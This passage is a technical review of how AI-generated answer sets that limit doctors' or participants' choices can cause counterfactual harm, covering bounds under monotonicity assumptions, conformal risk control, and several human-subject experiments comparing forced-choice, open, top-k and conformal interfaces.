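The harm in the example therefore lies anywhere between 0 and 16.4%. The lower limit is zero whenever the average improves or stays the same, which is why Kallus warns against calling a change with no average effect "harmless". If half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one, the new design may have changed nobody's behaviour or everybody's.

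Information about the cases can narrow the range. Kallus proves that data reveal the exact share harmed only where the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options. Such certainty is rare in medicine, but forced choice supplies it, because a doctor whose set omits the correct diagnosis is certain to be wrong. In those 50 cases, the harm is exactly the 30 diagnoses that the doctor would have got right alone. In the 950 covered cases, the doctor with the set is wrong 114 times, and anywhere from none to all of those errors could be in cases that the doctor would have got right alone. Total harm is therefore between 3% and 14.4%. The two extremes fit the same trial results:

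| Alone | With the set | Cases if harm is lowest | Cases if harm is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 730 | 616 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 144 |
| Wrong | Right | 106 | 220 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 134 | 20 |

The figures of 30 and 106 at the start of this section describe the column with the lowest harm.

### What follows from monotonicity

Before a hospital adopts the system, it has no data on how doctors answer when they see the sets. But it may have past cases with a known diagnosis and a doctor's unaided answer, and it can compute the set the model would have shown for each. Straitouri and colleagues show how much the hospital can learn from these records under each of the two forms of the monotonicity assumption.

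Working alone amounts to choosing from the full list of diagnoses. Under the untestable form, a doctor who is right alone therefore stays right whenever the set contains the correct diagnosis, and all harm comes from excluded answers. With *Ŷ* now standing for the answer that the person gives alone,

*H* = P(*Ŷ* = *Y* and *Y* ∉ *C*(*X*)).

In the example this is 30 cases in 1,000, or 3%. A hospital can count them from its records without showing anyone a set.

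The average form leaves room for more harm, because a set may hurt some doctors if it helps at least as many others. If 77 of every 100 doctors would diagnose a certain lesion correctly alone, up to 23 could still be wrong with a set that contains the correct diagnosis, and all 23 could be doctors who would have been right alone. The result is a pair of bounds:

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* and *Y* ∉ *C*(*X*)) ≤ *H* ≤ P(*Ŷ* = *Y* and *Y* ∉ *C*(*X*)) + P(*Ŷ* ≠ *Y* and *Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)).

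The upper bound adds every covered case that the person gets wrong alone. The example has 220 of these (950 − 730), so harm lies between 3% and 25%. The set can't harm these cases, and the bound includes them only as a ceiling on how many errors people could make with the set.

The trial gave a lower ceiling, 14.4%, because it counted the errors that doctors made with the sets. Straitouri and colleagues derive this tighter form of the bound in their proof before they use the monotonicity assumption. The average form of that assumption therefore substitutes for data on how people answer with the sets, and a hospital that has such data doesn't need it. The lower bound of 3% doesn't depend on it either.

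### Choosing a cut-off that limits harm

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for designers to keep average harm below a chosen limit. It extends conformal prediction, which limits how often a set misses the correct answer, to any bounded loss that never rises as the sets grow. In one test, a model marked the pixels of polyps in images of the gut, and the target was to miss no more than 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%.

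Straitouri and colleagues apply this to harm under the untestable form of monotonicity. A past case has a loss of 1 if the expert answered correctly without a set and the set would have omitted the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The procedure has three steps.

1. For each cut-off, count the past cases with a loss of 1. Call this number *k*, out of *n* cases.
2. Admit the cut-off if (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the limit.
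3. Among the admitted cut-offs, choose the one with the highest estimated accuracy.

The "+ 1" in the numerator counts the next patient as harmed by the set, which makes the rule slightly cautious. With 1,000 past cases and a limit of 1%, a cut-off passes with at most nine harmful exclusions. With 100 past cases, it passes only with none. With fewer than 99, no cut-off passes, so the designer must offer the full list. Under this rule, the average harm to new patients stays within the limit if they resemble the past ones and the untestable form holds.

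The earlier example with lists of different lengths shows what a limit can cost. Suppose the doctor alone would be right in 60% of the cases that each list leaves out:

| Diagnoses on the list | Correct out of 1,000 | Right alone but excluded | Harm under the untestable form | Upper bound under the average form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 120 | 12% | 28% |
| 2 | 846 | 60 | 6% | 26% |
| 3 | 836 | 30 | 3% | 25% |
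| 5 | 804 | 12 | 1.2% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 760 | 0 | 0% | 24% |

With a limit of 5%, the hospital can't use the most accurate list, which has two diagnoses, but it can use the list of three. Switching to three loses ten correct diagnoses but halves the harm. With a limit of 1%, even the list of five fails and only the full list passes, so the entire gain in accuracy disappears.

The upper bounds in the last column of the table are nearly useless as a guide to harm. A full list of ten diagnoses changes nothing for the doctor and so can't harm anyone, but its upper bound is 24% because the doctor alone is wrong in 24% of cases. Longer lists exclude fewer correct answers that the doctor would have given alone, but they also include the correct answer in more of the cases that the doctor alone gets wrong, and the bound counts both.

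The ordinary method can't control the sum of the bound's two parts, because one falls as sets grow and the other rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail by almost any amount when a loss is not monotone. Straitouri and colleagues instead divide the limit between the two parts, using one share to set a minimum length for the sets and the other to set a maximum. Any cut-off that keeps the sets between these lengths is safe. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) may offer a more direct method, since it shows that the guarantee requires only that the choice of cut-off be stable when the data change by one case. Monotone losses ensure this stability, but other losses can have it too. A better method of controlling the bound would not, however, make the bound tighter.

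### Tests on noisy photographs

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 photographs in 16 classes, with noise added at several levels. The data included more than 32,000 answers from 145 people working alone. The researchers dropped the noisiest versions, on which people did poorly, and built sets from five image models. They used a tenth of the images to find the admissible cut-offs and the rest to measure harm, and repeated this over 50 random splits. Nobody in this dataset had used a set, so the accuracy figures come from the simulated choice model described earlier, while the harm figures come from real unaided answers.

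On the hardest of the remaining images, people alone were right 77.1% of the time and the models between 69.1% and 84.6%. With every model, every cut-off that removed any options caused some harm. This is not very surprising, because harm is zero only if nobody would have correctly chosen an excluded option. The researchers calculated harm under the untestable form, but their figure is also the lower bound on harm, so the finding holds even if that form is false.

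The admissible cut-offs usually kept harm within the limit, and all five models showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm. With a limit of 1%, the most accurate systems were not admissible. They may have been close to admissible, because Straitouri and colleagues also note that cut-offs with harm close to 1% happened to be the most accurate. The method admitted such cut-offs more often when it had more past cases, so part of the accuracy lost under the 1% limit was due to a small calibration set.

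The trade-off almost disappeared on the two easier groups of images, where people on their own were right 86% and 90% of the time. A more elaborate rule for building the sets produced the same pattern as the simple one. The recorded choices of people who had answered from such sets also showed this pattern, although their accuracy differed somewhat from what the simulation predicted.

The results were much weaker under the average form. With one model, VGG19, the upper bound on harm was about 23% at every cut-off. That is also the share of the hardest images that people got wrong alone, as one would expect from the invented table. The method therefore could not guarantee that harm would stay within 1% or 5% with that model, even at cut-offs where the true harm may have been tiny. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the bounds is often large and call for other natural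 assumptions that would narrow it.

### What the measure leaves out

Like accuracy, this measure counts all errors alike. Straitouri and colleagues suggest weighting errors by their consequences, but this needs care.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that when outcomes have several grades, ranking options by how many people end up worse off can produce a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. But at least two-thirds are better off untreated than on weak antibiotics. The circle arises because the count ignores how much each patient gains or loses. It can't arise when answers are only right or wrong, because comparing the number helped with the number harmed then gives the same ranking as accuracy.

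The guarantee limits only the average harm. An average rate of 3% could mean 12% in one quarter of patients and none in the rest, and Straitouri and colleagues warn that this could lead to significant disparities between demographic groups. The guarantee also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. In medicine, a wrong label in the records could hide a harmful exclusion or falsely indicate one.

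The evidence comes from a single set of noisy photographs of bottles, dogs, ovens and the like. A doctor's errors may overlap with a model's much more, or much less, than ordinary people's errors do on such images. If the model tends to exclude the correct answer only when the doctor would have been wrong anyway, excluding it does little harm. Straitouri and colleagues suspect that answer sets built with this overlap in mind would cause harm less often.

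### Whether a higher average justifies the harm

Statisticians have debated this question in the context of medical treatments. Much of the debate concerns a hypothetical treatment that saves 49% of men and kills 21% who would otherwise have lived, lowering the death rate among men by 28 percentage points.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, present the case for judging by the average, though they say they don't promote either approach. When outcomes are uncertain, medical ethics often equates "do no harm" with due care. A doctor can meet that standard by choosing a treatment whose expected outcome for similar patients is at least as good as the alternative's, even if some of them would have done better without it. If a policy must also limit counterfactual harm, in general more people will die. In the invented lists, a 1% limit similarly reduces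 the hospital's correct diagnoses from 846 to 760. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment decisions on outcomes that nobody can observe.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, read the Hippocratic principle as implying that causing the death of a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved a life. Many people would probably feel similarly about diagnoses. If a doctor recognises a cancer but the screen won't accept it, the system seems to have wronged both doctor and patient in a way that it wouldn't have if the doctor had never recognised the cancer.

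Richens and colleagues quantify this intuition by giving harm extra weight. If harm is 3%, forced choice gains 106 diagnoses and loses 30, so it is worthwhile unless a lost diagnosis counts more than about 3.5 times as much as a gained one. If harm is 14.4%, it gains 220 and loses 144, and the break-even weight falls to about 1.5. Someone who counts a lost diagnosis double would therefore accept the system at 3% harm and reject it at 14.4%, although the trial results are identical. Someone who weights the two equally would value both cases the same, because the net gain is 76 diagnoses in each.

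One objection to counting harm is weaker for answer sets than for drugs. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that patients will almost never learn whether they would have done better without a treatment, so nobody can check whether a policy meant to avoid such harm worked. But a hospital that records the doctor's diagnosis before showing the answer set can later identify the 30 patients whose correct diagnosis the set excluded.

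Such a record might also bring the two sides closer together. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, return to the treatment that kills 21% of men and divide the men by whether they would have chosen to take it. The treatment lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among those who would have, and raises it by 70 among the others. Someone who looks only at averages would then also withhold it from the men who didn't want it. The doctor's own diagnosis could be used to divide cases in a similar way. If forced choice lowers average accuracy in the cases where that diagnosis is missing from the set, both sides have a reason not to force the choice there. They would still disagree if doctors are mostly wrong in those cases and choosing from the set usually corrects them.

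Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, take a middle position. They think some individual harm may be inevitable in any policy for a whole population, and look for the best average outcome that keeps the worst-case harm under a cap. If switching everyone to a better treatment would exceed the cap, they give priority to the groups with the highest ratio of gain to possible harm. In one example, switching raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, but switching could harm up to 15% of its members, compared with at most 5% of the second, so the second group gets priority. A hospital could use the same ratio to choose the kinds of lesion for which it restricts the doctor's choice.

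A cap is most attractive where a small loss in the average prevents a lot of harm. In a dosing model for the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could cut harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%. The choice between two and three diagnoses is a milder case, since the longer list halves the harm but gives ten fewer correct answers out of 846.

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative does at least as well on average and causes less harm. By that standard, forcing doctors to choose from the set would be hard to justify if an interface that also accepted other answers could save most of the 30 lost diagnoses and keep nearly all of the 106 gained ones. Whether it could depends on how well doctors judge when to go outside the set.

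## Experiments in which people had to choose from the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez asked online participants to classify noisy pictures with both interfaces, and people who had to choose from the set did better than people who could pick an answer outside it. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, or about 71 each. The earlier work used simulated experts, while this study used real people whose only relevant expertise was the ordinary ability to recognise things such as trucks.

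### The image study

Participants assigned each picture to one of 16 everyday categories, such as chair, clock, truck or elephant. The 1,200 pictures came from ImageNet16H, a public collection that includes every photograph at four levels of distortion. The researchers used only the second-strongest level, at which people often, but not always, recognise the object. Participants who could choose from all 16 categories were right 76.0% of the time. The classifier, a standard image model called VGG-19, was right 84.8% of the time.

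The researchers set aside 120 random pictures for calibration, which left 1,080 for the test. Since 120 calibration pictures allow only 120 cut-offs, they could work out every set that any cut-off would produce for each test picture. They spread all the combinations of picture and set over 715 questionnaires, so one participant might see a blurred truck with three options and another the same truck with nine. Afterwards, the researchers could look up how accurate people had been at every cut-off, without needing a model of how people choose.

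The open interface had an "Other" option that led to the remaining categories. If a set was empty, both versions offered all 16.

At every cut-off seriously considered for use, people answered correctly more often when they had to choose from the set than when they used the open interface. At very high error rates, where most sets were empty, accuracy with both interfaces approached unaided accuracy.

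The paper shows the best accuracy under forced choice only in a chart. The highest mark on the chart's scale is 87.5%, so the best accuracy was probably close to that. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* cites the study as an example of complementarity. If that is correct, the best accuracy must also have been above the classifier's 84.8%.

If the peak was exactly 87.5%, forced choice raised people's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Using the classifier's answers alone would have achieved 8.8 points of that gain, so only the other 2.7 depended on combining people with the classifier.

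The overall accuracy figures also count a set with only one category as a human success if that category was correct. They don't show how accurate people were at the best cut-off when they had more than one category to choose from, which a hospital would want to know if it hoped to benefit from its doctors' judgement.

The study also tested the theory's choice model, which predicts people's choices from their confusion matrix. The older method used this model to pick a cut-off, which did clearly worse with real participants than cut-offs learned from their live answers. The simulated expert was therefore not a good enough substitute for real people, at least for fine-tuning a system.

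### Accuracy and the length of the set

The theory predicts that accuracy falls as sets get longer, provided they all contain the correct answer. To test this, the researchers ranked the pictures by how often people had classified them correctly and divided them into five equal groups. Within each group, they compared accuracy across sets of 2 to 16 categories that included the correct one.

Accuracy fell as the sets grew, except on easy pictures. The paper reports the results on charts, so the figures here are approximate. On the hardest fifth of the pictures, accuracy fell from about 60% with short sets to about 30% with long ones. It fell from about 90% to 70% on the next-hardest fifth, and from about 96% to 90% on the middle fifth. People almost always classified the easiest pictures correctly, however many options they had.

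Both the more accurate half of the participants and the less accurate half showed this pattern. On the hardest pictures, accuracy ranged from about 70% down to 30% in the more accurate half and from about 50% down to 20% in the less accurate half, so even the more skilled participants did worse with a long list.

These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of length, because short and long sets came from partly different pictures. A set of two contains the correct category only if the classifier ranked it first or second, while a set of 16 always contains it, however low the classifier ranked it. People may also have found the pictures with low-ranked correct categories harder, which could partly explain why long sets look worse. Grouping the pictures by difficulty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the pictures within a group still differ. The researchers did not compare sets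 picture by picture because they had too few answers for each picture.

Another part of the study suggests that at least part of the decline comes from the extra options themselves. To see what would happen if monotonicity failed, the researchers took the answers people gave when the set contained the correct category and shuffled the successes and failures within each picture. If the decline had come only from differences between pictures, shuffling would have left it roughly unchanged. Instead, it produced more violations of monotonicity, most visibly on the hardest pictures.

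None of this confirms the untestable form of the monotonicity assumption, which concerns what each individual would have done. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer indirect evidence for it. Search methods that rely on this form found good cut-offs faster than methods that don't, and the researchers take this as a sign that the form may approximately hold. The evidence is weak, because one of these methods still chose a cut-off with accuracy only 3.8% below the best after they made the assumption false by shuffling the results for every picture.

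### Why forced choice won

The open interface did worse even though it lets people recover when the set omits the correct category. The researchers think this is because people also leave the set even when it contains the correct category. For example, a participant who sees "truck, car, boat" under a blurred picture of a truck may decide that it is an oven and click on "Other".

To support this explanation, they counted two kinds of answer under the open interface at each cut-off. The first was rescues, in which the set omitted the correct category but the person found it anyway. The second, according to the caption of their chart, was cases in which the set contained the correct category but the person failed. Taken literally, the second count would include people who picked a wrong category from inside the set. Forced choice doesn't prevent that error, so the comparison would be unfair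 to the open interface.

However, the formula on the chart is narrower than the caption and counts only needless departures, in which people answered from outside a set that contained the correct category. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe the count the same way in the notes they published with their code. Needless departures consistently outnumbered rescues, so the explanation is better supported than the caption suggests.

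Even so, the comparison assumes that everyone who needlessly left the set would have been right if they had been unable to leave. Some of them would have picked another wrong category instead. The person who mistook the truck for an oven might have settled on "boat". The full calculation at a given cut-off is

correct answers gained by forced choice = needless departures − rescues − extra wrong choices inside the set,

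where the last term is the number of wrong choices inside the set under forced choice minus the number under the open interface, for the same pictures and sets.

The doctor with 1,000 cases can illustrate this. Under forced choice, the doctor makes 836 correct diagnoses. The figures for the open interface are invented:

| What happens | Open interface | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the correct diagnosis and the doctor picks it | 810 | 836 |
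| Set contains it, but the doctor picks a wrong one from the set | 100 | 114 |
| Set contains it, but the doctor answers from outside | 40 | 0 |
| Set omits it, but the doctor finds it | 10 | 0 |
| Set omits it and the doctor is wrong | 40 | 50 |
| **Total correct** | **820** | **836** |

Forcing doctors to choose from the set produces a net gain of 16 correct diagnoses. It prevents 40 needless departures, but it also prevents 10 rescues, and doctors make 14 more wrong choices inside the set when they can't leave it.

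In the real study, the last term could be negative. If an "Other" button made people look less carefully at the categories in the set, they would make more mistakes inside the set with the open interface than under forced choice. Part of the advantage of forced choice would come from closer attention, so fixing people's judgement about when to leave the set wouldn't close the gap. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, but the five rows of the table would be if someone filled them in for each cut-off.

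The public data should make this possible. They include the answers from both interfaces, and the accompanying scripts already calculate accuracy under each and count the rescues and needless departures. The remaining step is to count the wrong choices inside the set under each interface.

Even with those counts, differences between the two groups of participants could explain some of the gap. The two versions had different consent forms, and the paper doesn't say whether participants were randomly assigned to a version.

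The result probably also depends on how accurate the people are compared with the model. Participants working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%, so a participant who chose an answer outside the set was usually wrong. A specialist who is more accurate than the model might choose outside the set less often, and with better reason. Comparing the interfaces separately for stronger and weaker participants could give a first indication of this, but the researchers used that split only to study set size.

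### A game with no single right move

Forced choice can restrict people's actions as well as their labels. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 1,600 online participants each played ten games in which they fought a forest fire on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread from the others to neighbouring healthy tiles. A tile with one tree has a 10% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour at each step, and a tile with nine trees has a 90% chance. A fire goes out by itself after three steps, but burnt tiles never recover. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over.

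The aid relied on an AI agent trained on 150,000 simulated games. For each burning tile, the agent estimated how the rest of the game would go if that tile were put out next. The aid used these estimates to choose, in three steps, which burning tiles the player could click on, and it faded out the others.

1. Rescale the agent's estimates to run from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for better moves.
2. Draw a small random bonus, usually below 0.02, and add it to every score except the best one.
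3. Allow the best tile and every tile whose score, with the bonus, is within a margin ε of the best score.

Suppose four tiles are burning, with scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.85 and 0, and the bonus is 0.01. With a margin of 0.10, a tile needs a score of at least 0.90 after the bonus, so the player can choose between the first two. With a margin of 0.15, the player can also choose the third. Unaided players had a margin of 1, which allows every burning tile. A margin of 0 usually leaves only the tile the agent would have chosen. The random bonus makes the average result change smoothly as the margin changes, which helps a search algorithm find a good margin.

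Unlike conformal prediction, this method doesn't use past cases with known correct answers, because nobody knows the correct move in most positions. It therefore offers no coverage guarantee, and the only justification for the margin is how well people play with it.

If the system rescales the scores afresh for each move, the player's freedom also depends on the worst move available, which seems a poor guide to how much freedom is useful. Suppose the agent predicts that the player will lose 30.0, 30.1 or 30.2 more tiles, depending on which of three fires the player puts out. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so a margin of 0.10 usually leaves only one move, though the choice hardly matters. If the predicted losses are 30, 33 and 90 tiles, the scores are 1, 0.95 and 0, and the player may also choose the second move, which is predicted to lose three more tiles than the first.

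With the best margin, players did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the agent alone. These percentages are reductions in tiles lost to the fire, with later losses weighted slightly less. If unaided players lost 50 tiles on average, the agent alone would lose about 36.0 and players with the aid about 35.2. As in the image study, the model alone could have produced most of the improvement over unaided people. The human contribution in this example is less than one tile per game, but any contribution is notable given how much better the agent was than unaided players.

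The 2.31% lead over the agent is statistically significant (*p* = 0.01), but it could shrink in a repeat of the experiment. The test pooled games with margins between 0.08 and 0.12, a range around the best result. The researchers had tried roughly forty margins, with 400 games at each, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the effect. The lead of about 30% over unaided players is far too large for this to matter.

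#### When a later move can make up for the loss

In the image study, a participant whose set omitted the correct category was certain to be wrong. In the game, excluding a move rarely makes a bad result certain. Suppose the best move is to put out a fire next to a tile with one tree, and the aid doesn't allow it. The fire has only a 10% chance of spreading to that tile during the step. If the aid allows the move at the next step, the player will probably have lost little or nothing, and may have put out another dangerous fire in the meantime. If the neighbouring tile has nine trees, the chance of spreading is 90%, and the player will probably lose that tile, and perhaps many behind it, because of the delay.

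The cost of an exclusion is therefore a matter of degree. For each burning tile *a*, let *V*(*a*) be the average number of healthy tiles left at the end if the player puts out *a* now and plays on with the aid. Excluding a tile costs

*V*(excluded tile) − *V*(tile the player chooses instead),

if the player would otherwise have chosen the excluded tile. This difference can be zero, or negative if the restriction prevents a mistake. It can also be large, because the forest doesn't grow back.

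A player can make up for an excluded tile later only with moves the aid allows, and the same agent that excluded the tile at one step scores it again at the next. If the agent scores a certain kind of fire too low, such as one that threatens a narrow bridge to a dense part of the forest, it may keep that fire off the list until it has burnt out or spread. Until then, the player cannot choose to fight that fire, even after spotting the danger. Repeated exclusions of this kind could do more harm than any single one.

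The paper doesn't count the good moves that were excluded or estimate how much excluding them worsened results. Someone could do both with a simulator, since the researchers recorded the state of the game and the player's action at every step. This would involve trying each excluded tile in a sample of positions, playing the rest of the game many times with simulated players, and comparing the results with those of the allowed tiles. The accuracy of the estimates would depend on how well the simulated players imitated real ones.

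Instead, the paper compares the full distribution of results. Whatever result one chose as the standard, players with the aid reached it in a larger share of games than unaided players or the agent did. This is a stronger finding than a better average, and it rules out the possibility that the aid helped most players while producing more disasters overall. But, as with the trials of doctors, the comparison can't show how many individual games would have gone better without the aid.

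### From online participants to experts

The participants were workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and earned £9 an hour. The best tenth of the wildfire players earned double. Otherwise, wrong answers had no consequences for participants. A doctor who must choose a diagnosis from a set and explain it if it is wrong might study the options harder than these participants did. The doctor might also stop using the system the first time it refused to accept an obvious cancer diagnosis. Both experiments measured performance over a single session, so they had little chance to detect either reaction. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with doctors and other specialists but note that these would be expensive. The image study cost £7,150 and the wildfire study £5,280.

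Familiar categories may make answer sets look less useful than they would be in a clinic. Participants in the image study already knew what a truck, a clock and an elephant were, so the sets could help only by removing wrong options. A list of diagnoses can also remind a doctor of a disease they hadn't thought of. On the other hand, every picture belonged to one of the 16 categories, whereas a patient may have a condition that isn't on the system's full list, in which case no cut-off can put it in the set.

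In both experiments, the person and the model also received the same input, which was a noisy picture in the classifier experiment and a grid in the agent experiment. The person had no additional information, such as a patient's remark that a lesion bled last week. The success of forced choice in these experiments is therefore little evidence of how it would perform when the person knows something important that the model doesn't.

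The researchers also divided a single collection at random into calibration and test pictures, so the two groups were as similar as possible. This protected coverage, which strongly affects the accuracy of forced choice. If the sets contain the correct category 95% of the time, and people then choose it 92% of the time, accuracy is 87.4%. If a change of camera lowers coverage to 85% and people choose as well as before, accuracy falls to 78.2%. At 80% coverage it is 73.6%, which is worse than the 76.0% that people achieved alone. With an "Other" button, people would have more omissions to correct, and rescues might outnumber needless departures. The interface with the button could then become the more accurate of the two, depending on how well people notice that the correct answer is missing.

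## Experiments in which people could answer outside the set

In the study of 2,751 people, those with an open interface answered outside a set that contained the correct answer more often than they found the correct answer when the set omitted it. Other researchers have compared open interfaces with single answers, fixed-length lists or no aid.

### Conformal sets against lists of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with preregistered comparisons. Each participant did one of three tasks. Some identified which of 20 objects appeared in a photograph taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds. Others identified which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. The rest identified which of 20 kinds of thing, such as an athlete or a company, a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to.

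For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal set, for a total of 450 people. Participants had to pick one label from the full list, which is what the paper means by "forced-choice". They could always answer outside the set, so the interface was open.

The screen also showed the coverage, for instance a 92% probability that the answer was one of the three emotions listed. It didn't show the model's ranking or the probability of each answer. Participants practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every response.

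The researchers chose the conformal cut-off so that the conformal sets had the same coverage as the top-three lists on past cases. The last column below shows the advantage of conformal sets over top-three lists, in standard deviations of participants' scores.

| Task | Model's top answer correct | Coverage of lists of three | Coverage of conformal sets | Average length of conformal sets | Advantage of conformal sets |
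|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

All three advantages are statistically significant. On the emotions task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three, even though the conformal sets contained the correct emotion slightly less often. Compared with no help, conformal sets raised scores by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. Neither kind of list made people consistently faster.

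Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one answer. When the model gave one answer a high probability, the conformal set showed only that answer, while the list of three added two wrong ones. In a follow-up test, the researchers kept the same coverage target but lengthened the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were about as accurate as before with sets of any given length, but fewer sets contained only one label.

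Beating a list of three is a fairly modest achievement, because on two of the tasks the model's first answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time, eight points more than people with conformal sets. Only the object task showed complementarity, and people beat the model on that task even without help. Conformal sets also seem to have done some harm there, because people who had them tended to be less accurate than people with no help on several objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets.

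#### Did people leave the right sets?

Participants chose an answer from the conformal set 95% of the time on objects, 92% on emotions and 99% on names, very close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the length of the set may help people see when to trust it. But someone who has read that the set contains the right answer 92% of the time could also match that rate by answering outside it on a random 8% of comments. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for sets that contained the right answer and sets that didn't, so readers can't tell which happened.

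The totals for the emotions task put bounds on people's accuracy. Out of 1,000 comments, the set contained the correct emotion for about 918, people answered from outside the set for about 80, and they got 591 right. If all 80 outside answers were correct, people were right on 511 (56%) of the 918 comments where the set contained the correct emotion. If none were, they were right on 591 (64%). On the other 82 comments, their accuracy could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%.

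People still got 409 comments wrong, and the set omitted the correct emotion for only 82 comments. At least 327 of the errors (80%) therefore occurred when the correct emotion was in the set. On this task, choosing badly among the available answers led to far more errors than excluding the correct one.

### Distorted photographs and very long sets

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, used a task with 1,000 possible labels. Each of 599 online participants labelled 16 photographs and earned 25 cents for each correct label. About 150 people worked in each of four conditions: no aid, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a 95% target. The top-one and top-ten displays showed the model's probability for each label. The conformal sets listed labels in order of probability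 without showing it. Everyone could search the full tree of labels, so people could answer outside the set in this experiment too.

Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy artificial blur, frost or snow, which didn't appear in the calibration cases, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them. The conformal sets still contained the correct label for most of these twelve, because the sets grew much longer.

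The researchers also divided the photographs by difficulty and by set length, with ten photographs in each group. The table shows people's accuracy with each display and, in brackets, the share of photographs for which the display contained the correct label. A dash means the paper reports that accuracy only in a chart.

| Photographs | Average set length | No aid | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
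|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy | 2.6 (shorter), 19.5 (longer) | – | – (100%) | – (100%) | – (100%) |
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | – | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Ordinary, hard, longer sets | 51.1 | – | – (50%) | – (90%) | 52.8% (90%) |
| Distorted, easy | 5.0 (shorter), 28.1 (longer) | – | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 23.6% | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
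| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 52.2% | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

(For the hard ordinary photographs, the paper's running text gives average lengths of 2.6 and 19.5. Its own table lists those lengths for the easy photographs, so the text probably has them in the wrong place.)

On easy photographs, conformal sets did no better than the other displays, and on the distorted ones they did worse. But this comparison favours the top label. A photograph counted as easy if the model gave the correct label a probability of at least about 49%, and the model's top label was correct for every easy photograph in the experiment, so a longer list could only add wrong answers.

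Conformal sets did much better on hard photographs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are especially useful for distorted photographs when the set is short, but this depends on what they are compared with. Compared with no aid, the shorter sets raised accuracy on hard distorted photographs by 21.5 percentage points, while the longer sets didn't raise it at all. Compared with the top-ten list, the longer sets had the bigger advantage (21 points, against 9 for the shorter sets) because the top-ten list was so often wrong. Even the shorter sets averaged about 30 labels, which is probably far more than a doctor would want to read.

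Over the whole experiment, people were right 41% of the time on their own, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten labels and 66% with conformal sets. The order could easily change with a different mix of photographs, since the researchers deliberately included many hard and distorted ones.

#### When the list was wrong

The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for displays with and without the correct label, but these figures can be worked out for some groups. On the easy distorted photographs, every conformal set contained the correct label, so 79.5% is the accuracy when the correct label was shown. On the hard distorted photographs with shorter sets, the top label was always wrong, so 16.9% is the accuracy when people saw only that label and the correct one was missing. People with no aid got 23.6% of the same photographs right. Seeing one wrong label seems to have lowered accuracy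 by about seven percentage points, although the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly.

The top-ten list lowered accuracy more on the hard distorted photographs with longer sets. It contained the correct label for only two of the ten photographs, and people were right 30.1% of the time with the list and 52.2% with no aid. If everybody saw the ten photographs equally often, those two can account for at most 20 percentage points of either score. On the other eight, people with no aid were therefore right at least 40% of the time (32.2/80), and people with the list at most 38% (30.1/80).

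Even at these extreme limits, people with the list were less accurate than people with no aid. The limits assume that people with no aid always got both covered photographs right and that people with the list always got them wrong. If the list made no difference on those two, accuracy on the other eight fell by about 28 points. People didn't have to choose from the list and could search for the correct label, so letting people answer outside a list doesn't prevent harm when the list omits the correct answer.

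People answered outside the list more often when it omitted the correct label, but still not often enough. On the distorted photographs, 48% of people with conformal sets always answered from the set, compared with 25% of those with the top-ten list and 3% of those with the top label. The people who always answered from the top-ten list did so even though it omitted the correct label for 30% of these photographs.

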